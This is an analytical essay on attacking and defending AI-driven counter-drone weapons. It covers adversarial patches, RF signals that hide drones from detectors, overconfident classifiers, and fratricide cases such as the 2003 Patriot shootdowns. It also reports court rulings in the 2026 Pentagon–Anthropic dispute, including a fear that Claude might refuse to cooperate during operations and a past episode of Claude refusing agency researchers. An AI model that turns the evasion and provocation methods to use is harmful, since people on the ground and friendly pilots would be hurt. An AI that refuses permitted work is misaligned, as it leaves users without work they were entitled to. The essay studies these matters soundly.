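A simplified classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If each weight has a size of 0.01 and an attacker changes every pixel by 3% of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

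10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

That is enough to lower a score of 0.93 to about 0.40. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.03. A person might not notice either change. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes to a given picture in roughly this way.

In combat, the attacker can't edit the pictures inside the gun's camera. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies the detection of cars from the air, gives this as the reason a physical attacker is weaker than the usual laboratory one. The attacker can change only the object or its surroundings, usually with a printed pattern called an adversarial patch, which has to keep working as light, distance and angle change.

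Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patches on cars. They trained a detector on overhead photographs and used full knowledge of it to design patterns to lower its scores. They placed the patterns either on a car's roof or in strips around the car. When they pasted the patterns into digital pictures, the detector's average precision (a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms) fell from 56% to 6% for the roof patch and 7% for the strips.

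But random patterns in the same places lowered it to 20% and 27%. Most of the fall therefore came from covering the car or its surroundings with anything at all, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the design of the patterns. Their other measure supports their view better, because the designed roof patch cut the detector's confidence by 73%, compared with 29% for a random one.

Outdoor tests used printed patches on three cars, filmed from heights of about 40 metres in a building and 60 metres on a drone. On the street, roof patches reduced the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. They worked almost as well on moving cars, at 29% and 34%. The strips, which had lowered confidence most in the digital tests, reduced the scores only to 43% and 75%. In the car park, one roof patch left the score at 75%, so even roof patches did not work reliably. The paper's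 table credits the outdoor results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so they may be older than the rest of the paper.

Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger effect in an experiment on actual drone detectors, described in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*. They attacked software that turns radio signals into pictures and searches them for a drone's transmissions. They designed an extra signal to hide one model of drone while leaving others detectable, and broadcast it from a separate transmitter.

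The researchers tested five detectors at 3, 5 and 7 metres. Without the extra signal, the detectors missed at most 10% of the target drone's transmissions. With it, they missed at least 87% in 14 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and 72% in the other. They missed at most 18% of the other drones' transmissions. In digital tests, random noise of the same strength made almost no difference, so the design of the signal mattered.

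The test conditions favoured the attacker. The drones sat idle in an office, and Gazit and colleagues designed the signal using stand-ins for all five types of detector. The attack was clearly weaker in digital tests against a detector type they had left out of the design. It also failed almost completely to hide another drone, the Mavic Pro, from two of the detectors. This kind of attack has little value for a Geran flying a stored route or a drone controlled through an optical fibre, because neither needs to transmit by radio.

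### From a car roof to a Geran

Neither experiment put a pattern on a flying drone, and fooling a gun turret would be harder. A car filmed from above shows the camera a flat roof about as large as the patch, whereas a Geran flying at a gun shows mostly its nose and the front edges of its wings. If a camera has a 2-degree view and is 1,920 pixels wide, a nose half a metre across at 800 metres fills about 34 pixels, so much of a fine pattern would blur away. The pattern would also have to keep working as the drone's apparent size doubles by 400 metres, and as its angle changes if it turns. The attacker would usually have to design the pattern without a copy of the turret's software.

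A patch affects only what the camera sees. It doesn't change the drone's speed or course, and a printed colour may not show up in infrared. So patches look more promising against software that relies on a single ordinary camera than against a system that also uses radar.

Whether a patch protects a drone also depends on how the turret combines successive pictures. Suppose the patch makes the classifier miss the drone in 60% of pictures, and that each picture is independent. If the turret must classify 15 of the 25 pictures in a second as a drone before it accepts the target, it will accept the drone in only about 3% of seconds. If it needs 5, it will accept the drone in 99%. The looser rule would still reject almost all random errors. A gull with a 1% chance of misclassification in each picture would pass about once in 230,000 seconds. Real errors are related from one picture to the next,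 so a good patch would do better than these figures suggest, but an attacker needs it to work for nearly the whole approach.

Patches could plausibly work against a fielded gun, but nobody has shown that they do. For now, Russia can get past one much more dependably by giving its drones faster engines.

### Wrong three times in four, and 90% confident

A classifier can also fail badly when nobody is trying to fool it. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of an experimental US Air Force program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

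The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the angle may have caused only part of the failure, though people often focus on it when they tell the story. Simpson did not say how much each change contributed. He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs.

The program is old and current classifiers are better, but the underlying difficulty remains. Project Maven, a US military program that uses AI to find objects in imagery, identified about 60% of them correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. Human analysts identified 84% correctly. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

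An attacker can exploit this kind of failure without knowing the mathematics of adversarial examples. A new airframe, an unusual approach angle or a foggy night may be enough to take the classifier outside its training data. The false confidence makes this more dangerous, because the crew can't tell from the score that anything is wrong.

### Two sensors out of three

Using several kinds of sensor is the obvious defence against evasion, but it takes more computing and careful calibration and synchronisation. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, describes these demands and still lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem.

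The protection the extra sensors give depends on how the weapon combines them. The table uses the earlier example of independent sensors that each catch 98% of hostile drones and wrongly flag 1% of 990 harmless objects a day. It adds an attacker who can reduce the share of hostile drones the camera catches to 10%.

| The weapon accepts a target if | Ordinary drones caught | Drones disguised from the camera caught | False alarms a day |
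|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera both agree | 96% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Either radar or camera detects it | over 99.9% | 98% | 20 |
| Two out of radar, camera and infrared agree | 99.9% | 96% | 0.3 |

The third sensor is valuable because the weapon can lose one sensor and still respond to the drone, without firing at every gull that triggers a single sensor. It would add much less than the table suggests if it failed in the same fog as the camera.

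Sky Sentinel also has several sensors, but its developers say its radar, camera and laser each do a different job. If a drone defeats any one of the three, the turret may be unable to aim. An extra sensor makes a weapon harder to evade only if it can take over another sensor's job.

### Retraining, refusing and widening the class

Ukraine recovers a lot of drone wreckage, so it can photograph new drone models and retrain its classifiers on the pictures. This should work well against a new shape or coat of paint, but it doesn't help against a drone that is too fast for the gun. Pictures of wreckage on the ground are also a poor substitute for pictures of the drone in flight. Defense One points out that enemy missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are, which is why developers increasingly add artificial pictures. *ARMOR* addresses the related problem of training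 detectors to resist patches when real pictures are scarce.

Frequent retraining also makes the weapon harder to study. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, which reports on a 2019 conference, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that an enemy can find the weaknesses of an AI system that stays the same and optimise against them, so he recommended constantly adjusting it. But each adjustment can make the classifier worse at recognising older drones, so engineers have to test it again before a crew can rely on it. An untested update could let older Russian drones through, even if Russia hadn't looked for a weakness.

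Software can also pass an unfamiliar object to an operator instead of classifying it. The classifier's ordinary score doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar objects, as in Simpson's example. A gun that fires at anything scoring above 50% will fire at an object scored at 90%, even if such scores are right only a quarter of the time and it should hold fire. Engineers can recalibrate the scores against known results, or add a separate check of how closely the object resembles the training data.

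When the gun leaves the decision to its operator, the operator has only six seconds to answer, so the weapon needs a default if no answer comes. Holding fire lets every new Russian model through until the next update, while firing means the weapon's real target class is much wider than its classifier suggests.

The defender's remaining option is to widen the class by relying less on appearance and more on what a threat can't avoid doing. Suppose 10 hostile drones and 990 harmless objects appear near a site in one day, and half of the drones are a new model. A narrow classifier catches 98% of the old model and 40% of the new one, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects. A wider rule treats anything approaching the site at more than 100 km/h as a threat. It catches 98% of both models but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless objects. The wider rule therefore catches about three more drones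 and produces about 40 more false alarms.

At $100 a burst, those false alarms would waste only $4,000 of ammunition, which is worth spending if each extra drone would have done $1 million of damage. But that figure excludes the harm to whatever the bullets hit. Gulls fly too slowly to satisfy this rule, so most of the extra false alarms would be helicopters, friendly drones and Ukrainian interceptors chasing a Geran towards the gun.

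## Can the weapon be led to shoot at friends or civilians?

A Ukrainian interceptor drone that chases a Geran towards a Kyiv bridge can satisfy the same engagement rule as the Geran, since both are small, fast and heading for the gun. A turret that correctly classifies the interceptor as a drone could still fire on it, because no radar or camera measures whose drone it is.

A classifier can recognize an object's type from physical traces, such as rotor flicker or wing shape, but often these don't show who owns it. Both armies in Ukraine, for example, fly many of the same commercial quadcopters. The defender has to identify the owner from a coded signal, a flight plan or an agreement about where friendly aircraft may go. Any of these can fail even when the classifier identifies the object's type correctly.

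### What silence means

Air forces identify their own aircraft mainly by IFF (identification friend or foe), in which an aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded query. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes two of its five modes. All coalition aircraft over Iraq in 2003 used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, so an enemy who recorded a reply could in principle imitate it. Mode 4 is encrypted and much harder to fake.

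A Mode 4 reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code doesn't reply either, nor does a harmless object such as a party balloon.

Figures from the Iraq war suggest how weak silence is as evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas protected by Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile. Suppose identification failed on 1% of the sorties. There would be 410 silent friendly flights and nine silent missiles, so about 98% of silent objects would be friendly. A weapon that treats silence as a sign of an enemy depends on its other conditions to reject nearly all of those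 410 flights.

### The Tornado

Patriot is an area-defence weapon and was not designed to shoot at small drones. In 2003, however, its crews also had permission to use it for point defence of their own battery against one narrow class of target, anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it appear on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

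According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. The ministry's board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, starting with the classification rule. The criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in service around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

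Widening a target class to catch unfamiliar drones carries the same risk. In Patriot's case, the broad rule added almost no protection, because aircraft launch most anti-radiation missiles and Iraq's air force never flew during the war. Nearly every object that Patriot put in this class was therefore bound to be a false alarm, though the crew could not have known that in the first days of the war.

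The identification failure had causes on both sides. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew theirs was broken.

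The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board concluded that this made the accident more likely. That is probably right for some kinds of fault, but a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have blocked a Mode 1 reply.

The crew had about one minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. Both figures could be right if the longer one includes the missile's flight and some time before the crew began to consider firing. Either way, the crew had far longer than the six seconds a gun turret has against a Geran-4. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

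But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

The battery was also short of information. The inquiry describes it as "operating autonomously", meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the machine fired without a person. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had known more about the air traffic.

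The Tornado followed the published procedures exactly, but the people who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly.

### The F/A-18 and the American findings

On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, died instantly. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, treats both his death and the loss of the Tornado as failures in the use of a highly automated weapon.

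The Defense Science Board found that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry found that the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the "ballistic missile". This is a stranger mistake, because a ballistic missile falls steeply at several times the speed of sound and a jet returning to its ship does not. In its public summary, the board doesn't explain how the mistake happened or who ordered the launch. It says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The full report is classified.

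The summary describes Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and says the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that such a design would be necessary against heavy missile attacks. But it suited Iraq badly, because friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every ballistic missile, and automation gives the crew less chance to notice that a target is friendly.

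Patriot did well at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were fratricides. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. But two is a tiny number compared with 41,000 sorties. Both comparisons are fair, since the first measures how far a commander can trust Patriot when it fires and the second measures how dangerous it is for a pilot to fly near one.

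In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

The board said the Mode 4 failures were "not exactly a surprise", since they had turned up in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them. It recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing radar tracks between air-defence systems, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

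### Two Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to draw such missiles away. By the usual account, the Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, two or three miles away, but nobody was hurt.

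In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising with its Phalanx gun on a target that a US Navy A-6 was towing. The gun shot down the A-6 instead. Both of its crew ejected and survived. The usual explanation is that an officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's engagement area. Phalanx's rule then allowed it to fire on the A-6, because an aircraft and the target it tows fly at the same speed on much the same course.

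### A balloon and a border drone

In February 2026 a high-energy laser built to shoot down drones twice caused trouble near El Paso, Texas. The Pentagon had lent the laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that CBP used it to shoot down a suspected drug-cartel drone that now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon* reports that the military had trained the CBP officials, and that they fired without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

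On the night of 10 February, the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso up to about 18,000 feet for ten days. It reopened the airspace about eight hours later, after the White House intervened, according to Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*. (Reuters dates the closure to 18 February, but NPR was already reporting it on the 11th.) Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

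The Trump administration blamed a cartel drone for the closure and said the threat had been neutralised. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, replied that lawmakers had heard a different explanation. The balloon story seems more likely. It depends on unnamed officials, but several news organisations reported it, and Demirjian's *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* still stated it as fact in April. Whether the laser hit anything is less clear, because the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it did not. The laser's own video, if it recorded any, would probably settle both questions.

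The better-established misfire came two weeks later, on 25 February, when soldiers used the laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. The drone turned out to belong to CBP, which had not told the Pentagon it would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* quotes a joint statement in which the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA acknowledged an engagement with a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace and promised to cooperate more closely "to prevent such incidents in the future".

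According to these accounts, CBP officials fired the laser at the balloon and soldiers fired it at the drone. None of the accounts describes the laser firing by itself or includes details on how much of the tracking or identification the software did, so the two shots are poor evidence about automatic classifiers. They do show how little it helps to know that something is a drone, since the soldiers had correctly identified their target as one.

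In March, the FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser at White Sands, New Mexico, to "specifically address FAA safety concerns" (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). In April, the FAA cleared it for use along the border. An FAA official told Demirjian that the risk would be minimal even if the beam touched an airliner. Even if that is true, the laser could still shoot down a friendly drone.

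### The rule or its use?

The six cases differ in who fired and in what went wrong.

| Case | Who fired | What was automatic | Fault in the rule | Fault in its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx, in automatic mode | Everything up to and including firing | Chaff could pass as a missile, and the rule ignored what lay behind it | Automatic mode with a friendly ship in the line of fire |
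| Yūgiri, 1996 | Japanese crew gave the order | Tracking and aiming | Could not tell an aircraft from the target it towed | The order came too early |
| Tornado, 2003 | US Patriot crew | Classification and the IFF query | Criteria far too broad | Missing codes, poor communications, badly planned route |
| F/A-18, 2003 | US Patriot unit | Most of the process; who ordered the launch is not public | Classified a jet as a ballistic missile | Operators trained to trust the software |
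| El Paso balloon, 2026 | CBP officials | Not public | None known | Wrong identification, and no notice to the FAA |
| CBP drone, 2026 | US soldiers | Not public | None known | No notice of the drone's flight |

Every case includes a fault in how people used the weapon. Better engineering could have made the first four less likely, but even a perfect drone classifier would have allowed the shot at the CBP drone.

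### From accident to provocation

An adversary who wanted to cause such an accident would need a friendly or civilian object within range, a weapon ready to fire, and some way to make the object pass as a threat. Nobody could have planned the Tornado's loss, which depended on a hidden electrical fault and a battery with poor communications, among other things. But an adversary who can make accidents more likely doesn't have to control any particular one.

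Jamming IFF signals would make the weapon more likely to shoot at friends. If jamming had raised the share of friendly sorties over Iraq that were silent from 1% to 10%, 4,100 sorties would have depended on the flight-profile rule instead of 410. At the same rate of error per silent sortie, two fratricides would have become 20. Commanders would notice and tighten the rules well before then, but tighter rules would help a real attacker.

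An ordinary attack can have a similar effect. Iraq's missile prompted the Missouri to release the chaff that drew the Jarrett's fire. There is no sign that Iraq planned this, but ships that sail close together with their guns in automatic mode take the same risk each time someone attacks them.

Imitating friendly drones works more slowly. Suppose 90 friendly drones and 10 hostile ones that have copied the friendly signal cross a sector in a day. The commander can trust the signal and let all ten hostile drones through, or stop trusting it and expose the 90 friendly ones to the guns. The attacker gains either way, as long as the copy is good enough. Unencrypted signals are the easiest to copy.

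Drone flights near civil air traffic are the most dangerous kind. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were responding to Ukrainian drones. The jet was badly damaged and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin acknowledged the following October that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. No public evidence suggests that Ukraine meant to endanger the airliner, or that the Russian weapon fired without a crew. But an attacker with fewer scruples could deliberately fly drones near civil aircraft.

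In September 2018, a Syrian missile shot down a Russian Il-20, killing 15. Russia accused Israeli pilots of deliberately using the aircraft as cover, which Israel denied. The missile system, an old S-200, had a human crew.

There is no well-known public case in which an adversary deliberately caused an automatic weapon to fire on friends or civilians. One may have gone unrecognized, because a successful provocation could look like an accident. The defender's investigators could reasonably conclude that a broad firing rule or a silent transponder was the cause. To prove intent, they would need captured orders or a pattern of flights with no other plausible explanation.

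Even so, provoking fratricide looks less dependable than using decoys or a faster engine. It works only if friendly forces happen to be in the right place, and the adversary often gains little. If a mistake meant losing only a $2,300 interceptor drone, and a missed Geran would do $1 million of damage, the gun should fire at an unidentified drone even if it had only a 0.23% chance of being hostile. The calculation is very different if a helicopter could be mistaken for the drone.

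Drawing fire towards people on the ground is more practical, because buildings don't move. A gun 800 metres from a drone that is 50 metres higher has to raise its barrel by less than 4 degrees, plus a little for gravity, so any bullets that miss fly on over the city. The attacker can use an unarmed drone and doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, only where the gun is and what lies behind the drone as it approaches.

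An adversary might also aim only to cause disruption. The object over El Paso, whatever it was, did no reported damage, but the closure led to flight cancellations in a city of nearly 700,000 people. By The Independent's figures, a full ten-day closure would have affected more than 1,000 scheduled flights. Most of the disruption came from the FAA's doubts about the laser and its quarrel with the Pentagon, so a settled procedure would remove much of an adversary's opportunity to cause it.

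### Keeping friends out of the line of fire

A no-fire zone prevents a weapon from firing in certain directions, whatever the classifier's score. Phalanx already has stops that keep it from hitting its own ship. Protecting the Missouri would have required a zone that moved with her. She was 270 metres long and at least two miles away, so she covered no more than about 5 degrees of the horizon as seen from the Jarrett. A 10-degree zone would have left the gun free to fire in 97% of directions. But the Jarrett's computer would have needed the Missouri's position continuously, and the gun could not have fired at a missile coming from that direction.

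For a turret in a city, the zones would have to be much larger. If planners rule out every direction in which a low shot could reach a block of flats, a gun on a Kyiv bridge might be able to fire over little more than the river. An attacker who worked out the zones could approach through them. Raising the minimum firing angle is a reasonable compromise, since most stray bullets would then pass over the nearest buildings. But those bullets would still land farther away, and the gun couldn't stop a drone that stayed below the minimum angle.

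Planners can also protect friendly aircraft by setting air corridors, where friendly pilots fly and crews hold fire. Both the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board concluded that better planning of this kind would have helped in 2003. A corridor works even for an aircraft with a dead transponder, so it is a useful backup to IFF. An enemy can follow friendly aircraft down it, so planners have to change the route often and tell everyone each time. Corridors are hard to use for an interceptor chasing a Geran, because it has to go wherever the Geran goes.

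Civil authorities can keep all other aircraft away. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) mentions a temporary flight restriction along the southern US border. It reprints the official announcement of a November agreement between five US departments, which sets up a joint process to evaluate and deploy drone defences. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) links the agreement to a recent surge in drone incursions over sensitive sites.

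The military has also begun to use the laser more. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports that it shot down 11 drones in the Rio Grande Valley in less than two weeks from late August, and that officials said they coordinated regularly with the FAA. That coordination should protect airliners, but it would have saved the CBP drone only if the agencies had also told each other about their own drone flights, which would cost less than any new sensor.

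Transponders let a drone identify itself without anyone having to plan ahead. Associated Press' *What to know about the counter drone technology* explains that larger drones in the United States must broadcast their owner's identity and their position. A missing signal doesn't prove that a drone is hostile, because a careless hobbyist can leave the transmitter off just as a smuggler can, and the country has more than 1.7 million registered drones. In a war, constant broadcasting also helps the enemy find the drone. A transponder that answers only a valid encrypted query reveals less, but is somewhat heavier and more expensive.

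The Tornado's case suggests testing the transponder in flight as well as on the ground. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Drone crews could do the same. If 100 interceptors fly near a turret each night and 2% of their transponders fail, an average of two will not reply each night. Adding a second, independent means of identification with the same failure rate would reduce that to one interceptor every 25 nights. The two systems would need separate power supplies, or one fault could disable both.

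None of these measures protects the people underneath, so the choice of ammunition matters too. The US Army's trailer-mounted Phalanx guns were meant for bases with people living around them, so they fire shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Sky Sentinel fires ordinary machine-gun bullets, which don't self-destruct, and shells large enough to carry a self-destruct fuse need a bigger and more expensive gun. A laser fires nothing that can fall, though its beam continues past the target. Interceptor drones create no stray bullets, but one that misses has to land or crash somewhere. Whichever weapon hits a Geran over a city, the wreck falls, sometimes with its 50 kg warhead intact.

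## Would a more general AI be harder to exploit?

Decoys, disguise and provocation all work better against a weapon that responds the same way every time. A fixed engagement rule stays the same even if the last forty drones the weapon destroyed were plywood, or if tonight's have been circling at the edge of its range without attacking. The case for a more general AI is that it could notice such patterns, work out that someone is exploiting it, and change its behaviour.

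The main benefit of a more general AI would be that it could adapt faster to new tactics. In the earlier example of ten drones reaching one gun together, four decoys let an extra 1.2 real drones through. If Russia repeats that raid every night and engineers need 30 days to write, test and install a better rule, 36 extra drones get through. If the software adapts after three nights, fewer than four extra drones get through.

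Some of this doesn't require a general AI. A short program could raise an alarm when the share of decoys in the wreckage doubles, as long as someone thought to have it count decoys. A general system might also spot a trick that nobody had listed, and it could use information from outside the gun's own sensors. For example, a system that could read flight notices might have spared the border agency's drone in Texas, if the agency had issued a notice.

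However, an attacker can mislead software that learns from attacks. Suppose a system uses a standard formula, 1 / (*n* + 2), to estimate the chance that an approaching drone is armed, where *n* is the number of unarmed drones it has seen in a row. By the earlier calculation, a $3,000 shot stops being worthwhile when that chance falls below about 0.43%. That takes 232 unarmed decoys, which cost $580,000 at $2,500 each. The gun would then ignore armed drones. A gun with a fixed rule would have wasted ammunition on all 232 decoys, but it would still have fired at the armed drones. A sensible designer would set a minimum for the estimate, which is a fixed rule.

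Adaptive software is also harder to test and supervise. If a weapon fires at no friendly aircraft in 30,000 independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of it firing at one is below about 1 in 10,000 per trial. But if the software changes after every raid, the trials tested a version no longer in use. If the weapon unexpectedly holds its fire, the operator has a few seconds to work out whether it has recognised a decoy or broken down.

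A more general AI also has more abilities for an attacker to exploit. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an image model that had learned to recognise written words classified it as an iPod. This trick doesn't work on a drone classifier that can't read. Similarly, an attacker could mislead a general model that reads flight notices by forging them. Large models can also take a second or more to answer, and a gun has only six seconds to stop a Geran-4.

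### Missile defence and sleeping soldiers

In 2026 this question became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose AI model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

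Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave his side of the dispute with Anthropic on a podcast in early March. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to pick out the right object to hit. Michael considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against something already attacking. In the other, a laser autonomously shoots down drones to protect a base full of sleeping soldiers, and he asked who could oppose that.

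The laser is a good case for automation but a poor one for general AI. It would fire at one class of target in one place, as Phalanx has done for decades, and that job doesn't require a general-purpose model. Michael also told the All-In podcast that mistakes would be tolerable because the laser would miss the drone. But a laser can also hit the wrong thing, as one did in Texas less than two weeks before the podcast aired.

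The missile example makes a better case for a more general AI, because an enemy could release decoys of a kind nobody has seen. But the system would still have to recognise one class of target very quickly, and engineers usually give that sort of job to specialised software. Wood and colleagues warn against lumping military AI systems together, and their warning applies to praise as well as criticism.

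Michael said that Anthropic offered an exception to its restrictions when he raised the missile example, and another when he raised drone swarms. He decided that making exceptions "doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He has a point, since a list of permitted uses, like an engagement rule, leaves out whatever nobody thought of. But a contract is easier to fix than a weapon in the middle of an attack, because the two sides can usually amend it while the weapon is still in development.

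The two sides disagree about what happened when Michael raised the missile example in December 2025. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. The contract drafts could show whether the second claim is true, and the court record includes emails in which the two sides exchanged draft language. No recording of the conversation is public. Anthropic also disputes other parts of Michael's account and describes the limits it wanted as narrow.

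In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. His objection therefore doesn't cover a turret whose operator approves each shot, or a supervised Phalanx. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that partially autonomous ones like those in Ukraine were vital and that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence.

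Michael and Amodei agreed about the technology more than their language suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". But Michael also told All-In that the Pentagon was not close to fielding an autonomous system that posed a real risk to civilians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, though it still wanted AI for "all lawful purposes". The two men mainly disagreed about who should decide when a model is reliable enough, and whether the supplier may hold the customer to the supplier's judgment.

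### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic refused to change its position, and in early March the Pentagon used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the first designation was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The limits on autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model, so they could not have stopped the software during a missile attack.

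On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case covers risks from "any person", whereas the law in the California case requires an "adversary". The majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, causing deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

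The evidence for such refusals was thin. The court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This was probably the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government raised in California. Staff at the agency were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. court gave weight to the refusals even though Anthropic had fixed them.

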